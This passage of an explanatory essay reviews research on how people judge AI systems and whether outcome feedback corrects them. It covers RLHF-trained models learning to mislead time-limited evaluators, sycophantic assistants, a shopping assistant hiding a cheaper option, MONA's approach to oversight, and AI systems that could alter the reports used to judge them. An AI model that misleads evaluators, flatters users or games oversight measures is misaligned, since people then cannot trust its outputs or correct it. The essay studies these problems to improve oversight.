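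*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), a second analysis of the same data, found that 67.3% of the estimates didn't change at all after feedback. Those that did change moved nearly as far as Bayes' rule implied, but this result makes people look more responsive than they were because it leaves out every round in which they didn't respond.

Some participants never changed their estimates of the AI's accuracy within any of the three tasks. Their estimates were off by an average of 29.5 percentage points throughout, while the other participants' average error fell from 30.5 points to 21.1. Those who never changed their estimates had seen results at least as surprising as the others had, so they had as much reason to revise them.

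Biswas and colleagues warn that people may learn something without changing their estimates. They may round to the nearest ten, decide a small change isn't worth reporting, or get tired of moving the slider. Jones and colleagues avoided this problem by also measuring whether people took the advice. Still, a developer who promptly shows evaluators the outcomes can't assume that all of them will use the information.

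People's estimates also carried over between tasks. If someone's estimate at the end of one task was 10 points higher, her first estimate in the next task tended to be 3 or 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues regard this as an error because they had set the AI's accuracy separately for each task. Outside the laboratory, it could be reasonable, because a system that is good at grammar may well be good at other things. But a manager who has checked her AI assistant's formulas may also trust its advice more without having checked any of that advice.

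Carry-over can also make people too suspicious. Biswas and colleagues cite research by Richardson and colleagues in which accurate feedback about one algorithm's poor results made people less willing to use unrelated algorithms.

Another experiment on AI recommendations, *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), gave people no explicit feedback, and they generally didn't learn over time. This fits what Jones and colleagues found, but the experiment had no group that received feedback, so it can't show that feedback would have made the difference. The paper proposes testing the effect of giving people feedback on both the AI's accuracy and their own. People need both to decide whether to follow the AI, because an AI that is right 60% of the time is worth following only if they would be right less often on their own.

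### Tracing a loss to its cause

Jones and colleagues showed people the correct answer to one question immediately after one piece of advice, so it was obvious which advice had been wrong. Feedback is rarely this clear outside a laboratory. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied a harder case, in which the result depended on a series of decisions and two AI advisers.

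The 26 participants each played six rounds of a naval battle game lasting up to seven minutes. Every minute, the player decided how many of her five aircraft to send to defend her own carrier and how many to send to attack the enemy's. One AI recommended a number for defense and another a number for offense. Players could see the damage to both sides during the game and a final score at the end.

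A full game therefore involved up to 14 recommendations and one final score. Players couldn't have worked out from the scores alone how much each recommendation had helped or hurt, even after six games with no luck involved. Watching the battle gave them more clues, but they still had to guess what would have happened if they had decided differently.

Defense was usually the main problem, and the timing of the attack mattered much less. Players did best when they waited after enemy aircraft arrived and then sent defenders a few at a time. Each defender could fly for only two minutes, so a player who launched several at once soon had none left. The defense AI recommended sending several immediately, so players needed to overrule it.

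After a bad game, however, many players kept the same approach to defense but attacked later. Parakh and Feigh suggest that these players blamed their losses on too little defense and held attacking aircraft in reserve. In effect, they stopped following the offense AI but kept following the defense AI, whose advice hurt their results more. After very bad games, players also tended to become more cautious overall, although the best approach to defense was less cautious than the AI recommended.

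The scores could also have misled players because Parakh and Feigh used well-trained AI advisers in the medium and hard games and poorly trained ones in the easy games. Scores were generally higher in the easy games, so a player who judged the advisers by her scores might have preferred the worse ones. Parakh and Feigh don't report whether this happened. The same thing could easily happen at work if people use their best AI tools for the hardest jobs and then judge the tools by how the jobs turned out.

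The evidence that players blamed the wrong adviser is only suggestive, because there were few players and Parakh and Feigh inferred blame from changes in how people played, without analyzing what they said about the advisers. A player might have attacked later because that was the easiest change to make, not because she blamed the offense AI. Parakh and Feigh also treated the highest-scoring strategy in these games as the best, so a better one may exist.

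The experiment also had no group that learned the effect of each decision immediately, so it can't show how much of the problem came from delay, from having two advisers or from the difficulty of the game. Parakh and Feigh recommend that interfaces show people how much each decision contributed to the result, but they haven't tested whether this helps.

### What people reward when no outcome arrives

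People who never learn the outcome can base their ratings only on the experience of using the system. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested what people reward in that situation. They created four assistants by giving one language model different instructions. One was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful, one to be mildly agreeable, and one to be strongly agreeable. The fourth had no special instructions.

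The four assistants were about equally accurate on ordinary knowledge questions, but they differed when a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer. The table shows how often each assistant still gave a correct answer at the end and, in a separate test, how much its help improved people's emails.

| Assistant | Correct after pressure | Average improvement in email score (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|
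| Accuracy first | 81.9% | 0.34 |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | 0.29 |
| Mildly agreeable | 44.7% | 0.32 |
| Strongly agreeable | 8.7% | 0.24 |

Naveed and Fain then had 200 people talk with one of the assistants about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day workweek should become standard. People rated the accuracy-first assistant as less respectful and less satisfying than each of the others. Its satisfaction rating averaged 3.76 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.41 for the assistant without special instructions, which people also trusted more. A developer who chose among the four by satisfaction alone would have rejected the one that best resisted pressure to give wrong answers.

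However, people rated neither of the deliberately agreeable assistants significantly higher than the one without special instructions. That assistant already agreed with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time on three tests, so there may have been little more approval to gain. The result counts against a simple version of the suspected loop, in which training for approval makes a system flatter people more and more. Developers could still end up with a fairly agreeable system and have no reason to make it less agreeable.

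The ratings don't show that people prefer wrong answers. They came from discussions of opinions, where there was often no correct answer, while the accuracy figures came from tests without human participants. The instructions also changed both the assistants' tone and their willingness to disagree, so people may have disliked how the accuracy-first assistant disagreed with them. A warmer version might have been just as accurate without losing approval.

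In the email test, 198 other people wrote two emails, received comments from one of the assistants and revised their drafts. People who worked with the accuracy-first assistant added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 for those with the mildly agreeable one. But the quality of the final emails didn't differ detectably among the four assistants. The 95% interval for the difference between the accuracy-first assistant and the one without special instructions ran from −0.13 to 0.18 points. A large advantage is unlikely, although 0.18 would be more than half of the average improvement.

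A language model graded the emails, and nobody sent them, so the grades were another judgment of how the work looked. A real outcome would have been whether the customer got the right headphones or the landlord dealt with the noisy neighbors. The assistants could only comment on the drafts, which limited how much they could help or harm.

The email result shows why outcomes won't always correct a preference for agreeable systems. In Liang and colleagues' simulated shop, a false claim led to a bad purchase, so ratings given after the purchase could penalize the claim. But if all four assistants help people write equally good emails, a developer who measures email quality accurately still has no reason to choose the assistant that puts accuracy first. The developer would then choose the one people liked using most, and that assistant would also answer people's questions about medicine and money.

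## Experiments that train models on human approval

Naveed and Fain instructed their assistants to be more or less agreeable, then measured what people liked. A developer who trains on approval instead starts with what people like, and the model learns whatever behavior gets more approval. Both Wen et al. and Liang et al. trained models this way and checked whether approval and usefulness diverged.

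### Three rewards and two tasks

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. The true reward is 1 if an output is correct and 0 if it isn't. The human reward is 1 if a person with limited time judges the output correct. The training reward, the only one the model learns from, is an automatic stand-in for that person, because having people judge every output during training would cost too much. They expected the stand-in to share people's weaknesses, so that a model trained to exploit it would also mislead people.

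To test this, they needed tasks whose true reward they could determine without asking the evaluators. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and argued for its choice. Three to five people with no time limit had already determined the right answer. In the programming task, a program counted as correct if it passed every test in the benchmark. These tests were far more thorough than any an evaluator could write in a few minutes, though coding benchmarks can contain flawed tests.

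The reading evaluators were 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes per question. The programming evaluators were 10 students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. Wen and colleagues initially hired more people but dropped those who did badly in a practice round, including some who simply agreed with the model, so the remaining evaluators were probably better than average.

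| Task and training reward | Change in approval | False positive rate before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a model of earlier judges' verdicts on this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, with a model of votes on Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, with the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the first reward, the false positive rate rose by 24.1 percentage points on reading questions and 18.3 points on programming. Wen and colleagues calculated these rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the increases. With the same reward, the evaluators' overall error rate on reading questions rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

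The evaluators were no less careful with the trained model's outputs. Readers used their full three minutes on outputs from both before and after training. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Depending on the reward, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors on the trained model's outputs, so a few easily misled people can't explain the result.

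According to the evaluators' comments, they could often spot the untrained model's wrong answers because the answers contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. The trained model's wrong answers were more consistent and seemed better supported. Its wrong programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that programmers usually look for. This resembles the wicked environment in which an evaluator learned to treat clumsiness as a sign of error and then encountered errors that were no longer clumsy.

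The same people judged both models' outputs over the same period, so the experiment shows that training exploited a fixed weakness in their judgment, not that their standards drifted. The study took about 150 hours of human work, roughly three per evaluator, which is little time for standards to change. Researchers could look for early signs of drift in records like these by checking whether evaluators accepted more of the untrained model's wrong answers late in the study than at the start.

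The models were Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder, each with about 7 billion parameters, and both are very weak by 2026 standards. Stronger models are better able to mislead people, but they can also win more approval by being right, so the effect may be larger or smaller for them.

### Why running the programs didn't help

The programming evaluators could run each program but relied on a few simple tests, and Wen and colleagues designed the training reward to resemble that habit. The evaluators' verdicts correlated more strongly with passing the two simplest tests (0.59) than with full correctness (0.49). The correlation between one evaluator's verdicts and another's was 0.63.

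One incorrect program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests but passed all four tests an evaluator wrote for it. If she had drawn four tests at random from the benchmark, the program would have passed all of them only about one time in 200, so her mistake was mainly in the kind of test she wrote. Ten more simple tests might have made her more confident without exposing the error, but one large or unusual input could have revealed it.

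Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on the true reward and had people judge answers to a random sample of 160 questions. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate increased much less than it had with training on the stand-in. On programming questions, people's confidence became better calibrated. On reading questions, they often said they were unsure, because training had rewarded the right answer without making the arguments more convincing.

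In this comparison, a thorough outcome signal reduced the problem without better evaluators. It changed what the model learned, so people with the same weaknesses had fewer misleading outputs to judge. The models were more often right, but approval rose only slightly and in one case fell. A developer who tracked only approval would have had little reason to prefer this kind of training.

Wen and colleagues then tried to detect wrong outputs from the model's internal activity, without relying on evaluators. Their method worked almost perfectly on another model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than guessing on the models trained for approval. Detecting deliberately trained flaws is therefore poor evidence that a method would catch errors that training produced by accident.

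### A reward model that never received the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reran this work's code and report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that their trained models gave the same letter, always A or always B, for about 98% of the reading questions. They traced this to the code, which cut each passage to 482 tokens before giving it to the model. A newer language model judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received no passage.

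The model being trained usually couldn't work out the right answer, then, and the reward model couldn't have recognized it, so training could only make the argument sound more convincing.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the whole passage. They also switched to Llama 3.1, which can process longer texts, and instructed it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. When they removed the full passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance and did not fall as the reward rose. The full passages therefore seem to account for most of the gain, while the newer model or the new instructions prevented the decline.

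The human evaluation was not repeated on the corrected model, so it is unknown whether its wrong answers would still have been unusually convincing. Accuracy and persuasiveness can rise together, so a model that is wrong 28% of the time may fool people on a larger fraction of its errors than a less accurate model did.

The programming result has held up better, though partly because nobody has repeated it. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs. Chandna and colleagues write in the LessWrong version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the programming effect.

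In a reply included in the same post, the original researchers say they withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model on purpose, because a person with a few minutes can't check a long text either. They add that many developers outside the largest companies also cut long inputs. A commenter objected that the original paper had presented its methods as standard practice, and that later papers had cited it as an example of a problem that arises naturally.

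The objection is fair, and the reading result is weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF than it first appeared. But we can learn more about outcome signals from the two experiments together than from either alone. Training produced persuasion when the automatic judge had nothing to check an argument against, and mostly correct answers when it had the whole passage. A hired rater falls somewhere in between, since she has the passage but no time to read it all.

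Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback gives a model some reason to mislead people, and they say this has already happened in products whose developers trained on feedback from users. They question only how strong the effect is when developers train on ratings from hired evaluators.

### Foresight and hindsight

Wen and colleagues' evaluators could in principle have found the errors in what they were shown. Liang and colleagues, by contrast, studied advice whose value depended on what happened later, so nobody could have checked it from the conversation alone. An ordinary rating of such advice is a forecast of how it will turn out, and *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise describes human feedback as "inherently prospective".

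Let s be the state of the world, such as which televisions really have 8K resolution, and let z be the shopper's state of mind after talking to the chatbot. Let EU(s, z) be the benefit she can expect if the world is in state s and she acts on z. Liang and colleagues define two values, which differ only in where s comes from:

Foresight value: V(z) = the average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from b(s | z)

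Hindsight value: V(z) = the average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from P(s)

Here b(s | z) is the shopper's belief about the world, which the conversation has shaped. P(s) comes from a source that never received the conversation. In Liang and colleagues' training, that source was a language model that simulated the outcome. When a real outcome is available, s is what turned out to be true.

Suppose a television has a 10% chance of being 8K. Buying it is worth +1 to the shopper if it is 8K and −1 if it isn't, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the chatbot tells her that the odds are poor, she buys nothing, and the foresight and hindsight values are both 0. If it convinces her that the chance is 95%, she buys the television. The foresight value is then 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, but the hindsight value is 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80. Exaggerating therefore earns the chatbot a higher reward than telling the truth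 if it is trained on foresight, but a lower one if it is trained on hindsight.

The chatbot can raise the foresight value just by making the shopper more hopeful, but it can affect the hindsight value only through what she buys. Exaggeration therefore raises the hindsight value only if it happens to lead her to a better purchase.

How long the rater must wait depends on how much later consequences matter. A week may be long enough to judge a television but far too short to judge a pension. Liang and colleagues discount a benefit t steps away by a factor of γ^t, where γ is below 1. If a rater sees N steps of consequences, her comparison of two systems can be off by at most γ^(N+1) of the largest possible difference between them. With γ = 0.9, that limit is about 31% after 10 steps and less than 1% after 50. With γ = 0.99, which gives the distant future more weight, the limit is still about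 60% after 50 steps.

### Training the shopping assistants

Liang and colleagues trained Llama 2 and Llama 3 models to advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses. A larger language model played the customer, decided what to buy, simulated the outcome and compared the advice from two chatbots. The training used 10,000 of these comparisons for each kind of advice.

They measured the advice by its true utility, which was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if her purchase lacked the feature she required. If the purchase had the feature, the utility was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price she paid, so the maximum was 1.

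As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose and utility fell. By the end, the Llama 2 shopping assistant had an average satisfaction score of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its average utility was −0.71, so on average its customers would have been better off buying nothing. The assistant trained with simulated hindsight reached a utility of 0.18, still far below 1.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use Llama 3 assistants in ten shopping scenarios. Half used an assistant trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained on hindsight ratings. Participants decided whether to buy an item and rated the service. Those who bought one then learned whether it had the required feature. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item.

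| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Before learning the outcome, people rated the two assistants about equally, so a developer who compared only those ratings could not have told which assistant gave good advice. People who gave the hindsight-trained assistant higher first ratings also tended to have made better purchases, but for the other assistant there was no detectable connection between first ratings and purchase quality.

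The near tie is also good news for developers, because accuracy barely reduced approval in this setting. Naveed and Fain found a larger reduction for their accuracy-first assistant, but that assistant contradicted people's opinions, whereas the shoppers wanted a fact and had no opinion to defend.

Liang and colleagues also gave Llama 3, which they had trained only on shopping conversations, four sets of tests for made-up information. Its average accuracy rose from 44% to 50% after hindsight training and was 43% after training on immediate ratings. This supports the idea that correcting a model on tasks where outcomes are available can make it more truthful on tasks where they aren't. But most of the improvement came from two of the four sets, so it may not generalize widely.

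### What the shoppers didn't learn

The outcomes in this study were unusually easy to learn from. They arrived within minutes, were always true and concerned a single feature of a single purchase. The purchases were also imaginary, and the researchers told people which feature to want, whereas a real buyer might blame herself for a bad choice or never notice the fault.

People who didn't buy anything received no new information before their second rating. If an assistant wrongly talked someone out of a good purchase, she had no new reason to penalize it in her hindsight rating. This is another case of selective feedback, and it could train an assistant to be too discouraging.

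Buyers, too, learned only about the item they chose. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a customer wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers have them, at $950 and $770. The hindsight-trained assistant mentions only the $950 one and says it is the only option that meets the requirement. The customer buys it, finds that the racks adjust and has no reason to complain. Liang and colleagues present this as a failure of partial hindsight, which they note may still encourage an assistant to conceal prices. Their fuller version of hindsight reveals the facts about every option, which real shoppers seldom learn.

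The ratings used in training came from a language model rather than people. Liang and colleagues compared its choices with the majority choice of 30 people in each of ten scenarios, and all ten matched. That is encouraging but not conclusive, because if the true rate of agreement were only 75%, all ten would match about one time in 18.

The most important gap for the question of drift is that nobody measured whether the shoppers judged the next assistant better. The researchers limited each person to one scenario because a bad experience might change how people saw chatbots. That was sensible for comparing two assistants, but it excluded the effect that would show whether an outcome improves someone's later judgment. The second rating shows only that people correct a particular verdict when someone tells them it was wrong. A second round with a new assistant and a different product would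 show whether they had also learned to ask for the specification sheet.

### Simulated outcomes and outcomes a system can influence

Liang and colleagues' results somewhat support their view that an independent simulation can help even if it is inaccurate. When a small Llama 2 model simulated the outcomes instead of the large one, the trained assistant's utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

But a simulator that is independent of the chatbot can still be exploited. Suppose it consistently overrates how long a certain brand of television lasts. The chatbot can't change that prediction by flattering the shopper, but training would still reward it for recommending the brand, because the shopper's hindsight rating would reflect the simulator's error. The simulator in the shopping experiment had little room for such errors because it could look up each product's features, but the outcome of a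 reorganization or a course of treatment can't be looked up in advance.

Approval training can also make a simulator worse. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) concerns models that initially predict the outcomes of actions accurately and are then trained on people's comparisons, with the same formula used for RLHF reward models. According to the paper, the average size of the resulting errors is a poor measure of the harm they do. If someone acts whenever the estimated risk is below 5%, an error that lowers the estimate from 6% to 4% changes their decision, but a larger error that lowers it from 60% to 30% doesn't. A developer who uses one model both to give advice and to simulate the results of that advice should therefore check the simulations against real outcomes, especially near the point where people change their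 decisions.

Training on outcomes has a further danger when the system can influence them. *MONA* (2025), short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, proposes almost the opposite of hindsight ratings. Each step earns an immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves future prospects. Later results don't count toward the reward for earlier steps. Training therefore doesn't encourage long schemes that the overseer doesn't understand, because their early steps would earn no extra approval. The system could still learn to mislead the overseer about a single step, which the paper considers easier to fix.

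*MONA* relies on the kind of forecast that Liang and colleagues distrust, but the two proposals deal with different failures. The shopping chatbot could change what the customer expected, but not the television's resolution. An AI system that manages a company's software for months might be able to change the reports people later use to judge its work, and a rating based on those reports would reward it for doing so. Which proposal is better depends on whether the system can more easily influence the overseer's forecast or the measured outcome.

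Under *MONA*, a change in the overseer's standard would directly change what the system is trained to do, because no later result would penalize the steps she wrongly approved. Without training the system on outcomes, developers could still show her how the steps she approved turned out, along with some she rejected, and test whether her next forecasts were more accurate.

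## Records from software, mathematics and chatbots in use

Outcomes should be most likely to correct human judgment in software, where they arrive quickly and are available for rejected work too. But a programmer who sees at once that her program works may still be wrong about whether AI helped her write it faster.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial by METR, an organization that measures the abilities of AI systems. Sixteen experienced developers chose 246 tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a random draw then decided whether they could use AI for that task. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude models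 from early 2025.

The developers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%. After the study, they estimated that it had saved them 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% interval 2% to 39%). Experts in economics and machine learning predicted larger reductions than the developers had, of 39% and 38% respectively.

The developers could tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. But they were wrong about whether AI increased or reduced the total time.

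Running the code couldn't correct this belief. A developer can learn from a test that her program is wrong, but not how long it would have taken to write by hand. She does each task only once, so she has to guess. Screen recordings showed that developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and reviewing the results. Some said the work took less effort, which they may have mistaken for speed.

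The developers recorded their own time on every task, and that data could have corrected them. But the average developer had only about nine tasks with AI and seven without, and the tasks differed in difficulty. Even across all 246 tasks, the slowdown was 34% in the raw averages and 19% after Becker and colleagues adjusted for difficulty. A developer comparing her own averages could easily have reached the wrong answer, and would have learned more from the pooled results, as doctors do from a trial.

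The developers misjudged how useful the tool was, but they seem to have kept a demanding standard for code. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and three-quarters said they read every line of AI-generated code. Becker and colleagues also saw little difference in quality between work done with and without AI. A person can therefore judge each output strictly and still be wrong about whether its source is worth using.

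People seem to be poor at judging how much time a tool saves them, and they can underestimate it as well as overestimate it. In *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*, Lobentanzer (2026) contrasts METR's trial with an earlier one in which freelancers wrote a simple web server. Those with AI finished 56% faster but estimated a gain of only about 35%. Lobentanzer also cites a study of 252 physicians who used AI to write their notes. Of these, 86.5% thought it had reduced their documentation time, but the reductions they perceived were not associated with the measured changes.

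### When people stop working without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported these changes in working time when AI was allowed:

| Developers | Estimated change in time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 who returned for the second | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new ones in the second | −4% | −15% to +9% |

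Both of the later intervals include zero, and METR doesn't consider the estimates reliable. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. Lower pay, at $50 an hour instead of $150, probably also made developers more selective. Some developers ran several AI agents at once or did unrelated work while an agent was busy, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

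METR thinks the developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026, and wrote in a February progress report that the new data suggest a material acceleration (METR, 2026). It also thinks the raw figures understate the gain, because the tasks missing from the data were the ones people expected AI to shorten most. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis on a personal blog, estimated a gain of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had predicted AI would shorten substantially. If that difference is real, the developers could partly predict where AI helps.

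The first trial is therefore still good evidence that experienced people can misjudge how much AI helps them, but it is out of date as evidence that AI slows them down.

The second trial's breakdown is an example of selective feedback. Once people are convinced that AI helps, they stop working without it and no longer produce the comparison that could prove them wrong. This happens whether or not they are right. Like Einhorn and Hogarth's waiter, a developer can test her belief only by doing what she expects to work worse, which for her means doing by hand the tasks where she thinks AI would help.

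Reading about other people's mistakes may help where personal experience doesn't. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR weakly favors the explanation that these employees knew about the first trial and adjusted their estimates, but they may also have overcorrected or done different kinds of work.

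The largest claims in the survey look doubtful. Seven people gave at least two answers of tenfold or more. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain in value.

### Tests that reject good code and pass bad code

A test checks only what its author thought to check, so it can be hard to tell whether code works, even though that should be easier than telling whether it saved time. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study wrote only a few simple tests. Professionally reviewed test suites have also had serious faults.

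SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects. A model receives a problem description and the project's code, and must write a fix that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI released the set in 2024 after three engineers had reviewed each candidate problem, and developers widely used it to compare models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the model o3 hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each of these problems, and 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults in the tests or the description.

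In one case, the tests required a function named "get_annotation", but the description never mentioned that name, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. In another, the description covered one bug but the tests checked for three.

OpenAI also found that the models' training data included some of the answers. GPT-5.2 reproduced the original human fix when given a short piece of one problem description. Passing a test is therefore no longer independent evidence of skill, since the model may be reproducing a fix from its training data.

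The audit covered problems that a strong model often failed, so it was much better suited to finding tests that were too strict than tests that were too lenient. The faulty problems it found make up about a sixth of the whole set. The audit cannot be used to infer how many wrong programs the remaining tests accept.

These faults took about a year and a half to find, even though researchers were using the tests constantly. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, had earlier been confident that only 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty. It now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. OpenAI investigated after progress slowed. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and it was unclear whether the models or the tests were causing the remaining failures. OpenAI would have had less reason to investigate if progress had not slowed.

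OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew that recommendation as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Some have tests so incomplete that a partial fix can pass. Human engineers judged this to be the most common fault in 9.4% of all the tasks, compared with 4.1% in a review by AI agents with human supervision. The AI-assisted review may have missed lenient tests, or the engineers may have been too quick to flag them.

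Models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. A score that rises that way is hard to interpret, even though it comes from running the programs.

METR (2026) asked people who maintain three of the projects whether they would accept AI-written fixes. Four maintainers reviewed 296 fixes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. Some of the rejected code was badly written or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other parts of the program, and some didn't solve the original problem.

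METR warns against reading this as a limit on what the models can do. The AI systems had only one attempt, while human contributors normally revise their work after comments. The newest models in the study date from 2025. The maintainers also couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, although METR told them that the fixes had passed tests.

To measure the inconsistency, METR had the maintainers also review 47 of the original human fixes. The projects had originally accepted all 47, but the maintainers accepted only 68%. They may have been stricter than the earlier reviewers or less able to judge old code out of context, and the projects' standards may have changed. Such variation could easily be mistaken for drift.

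A maintainer's decision is a form of approval. When she rejects working code because it is hard to read, she is predicting that it will slow people down later, and she may be wrong. So even when a fix passes every test, this important question can still depend on her judgment. METR notes that maintainers' standards may shift substantially as AI systems write and review more code. Showing them the same 296 fixes again in a few years would help reveal such a shift.

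### More code and less review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, and merging it normally requires a colleague's approval, so a developer who doubles her output also doubles the work for her reviewers. The approval requirement also meant that the company's measure of success was close to a count of approvals.

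The company nearly reached its target after ten months. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they first used AI and kept rising as they gained experience with it. The added pull requests were larger and included more new features and bug fixes, so the increase didn't come from splitting work into smaller pieces. By the end, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

Each reviewer was by then handling about twice as many pull requests. Automated review soon covered more pull requests than human review did, and a growing share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment. Yet the share of changes that developers later reversed and the rate of later fixes both stayed flat.

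The share of changes that developers reverse can stay steady while code gets worse, because they reverse a change only if they notice a fault and trace it to that change. Suppose that 4% of changes have a serious fault and developers find half of these, so they reverse 2%. If the share with serious faults rises to 8% and busier developers find only a quarter of them, they still reverse 2%. A steady share of accepted work is even weaker evidence of quality, since reviewers may have become more lenient. An optimist could still reasonably conclude that AI wrote code as good as before, that automated review caught the errors, and that people stopped commenting because there was less to criticize.

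The data don't show which of these explanations is correct. They also don't show whether reviewers' standards drifted, because a reviewer with twice the work may approve more quickly only until the load falls.

Human reviewers may be checking code less closely as AI projects produce more of it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. It quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code anymore. Fewer comments per line could also mean that the code is more routine, but Selsam's remark suggests that some people have largely stopped reading it.

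People who don't read the code have no standard for judging it that could drift, so finding faults depends entirely on tests and later failures. They will also learn less from those failures, because they can't connect a crash with something they once saw in the code and thought harmless. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors pick pieces of AI research work and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI help. If they couldn't, the work would stop until they could. Such an audit would check whether people understand the work, but they could understand it thoroughly and still be wrong about whether it was a good idea.

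Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to the MIT Sloan article *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* Downloads are closer to an outcome than coding activity is, because somebody has to want the product, but they are still a poor measure of quality. Users have limited time, so if all software improved, they might switch between products without downloading more. A company's internal tools may also be valuable without anyone outside downloading them.

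A manager who tracks only activity will therefore see a large improvement, even though downloads may not have increased at all. Neither figure measures whether her developers have become better or worse at recognizing good code.

### What a proof checker leaves open

Mathematics has a much stricter test than software, because a proof covers every case that the theorem mentions, while ordinary software tests try only some inputs. Lean is a language for writing theorems and proofs that a computer can check. Each step must follow from axioms, definitions or theorems already proved, and a small program called the kernel checks the finished proof. If the kernel accepts the proof and the author hasn't added extra assumptions, the theorem as written follows from Lean's axioms, barring a fault in the kernel.

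A confident tone doesn't affect whether a proof assistant's kernel accepts a proof. The kernel usually returns a result quickly, checks proofs the same way whether or not a mathematician liked them, and shows which step failed. Its result is about as good as an outcome signal gets in delay, coverage, traceability and independence.

But someone still has to check that the theorem as written is the theorem people care about. The twin prime conjecture holds that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, like 11 and 13. One way to write it is:

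For every number n, there is a prime p greater than n such that p + 2 is also prime.

If the author leaves out "greater than n", the statement becomes trivial, because p = 3 works for every n. Lean would correctly accept the proof, and a careless reader might think a machine had confirmed a famous open conjecture. A definition can contain the same kind of mistake, which is harder to spot when the definition is several pages long.

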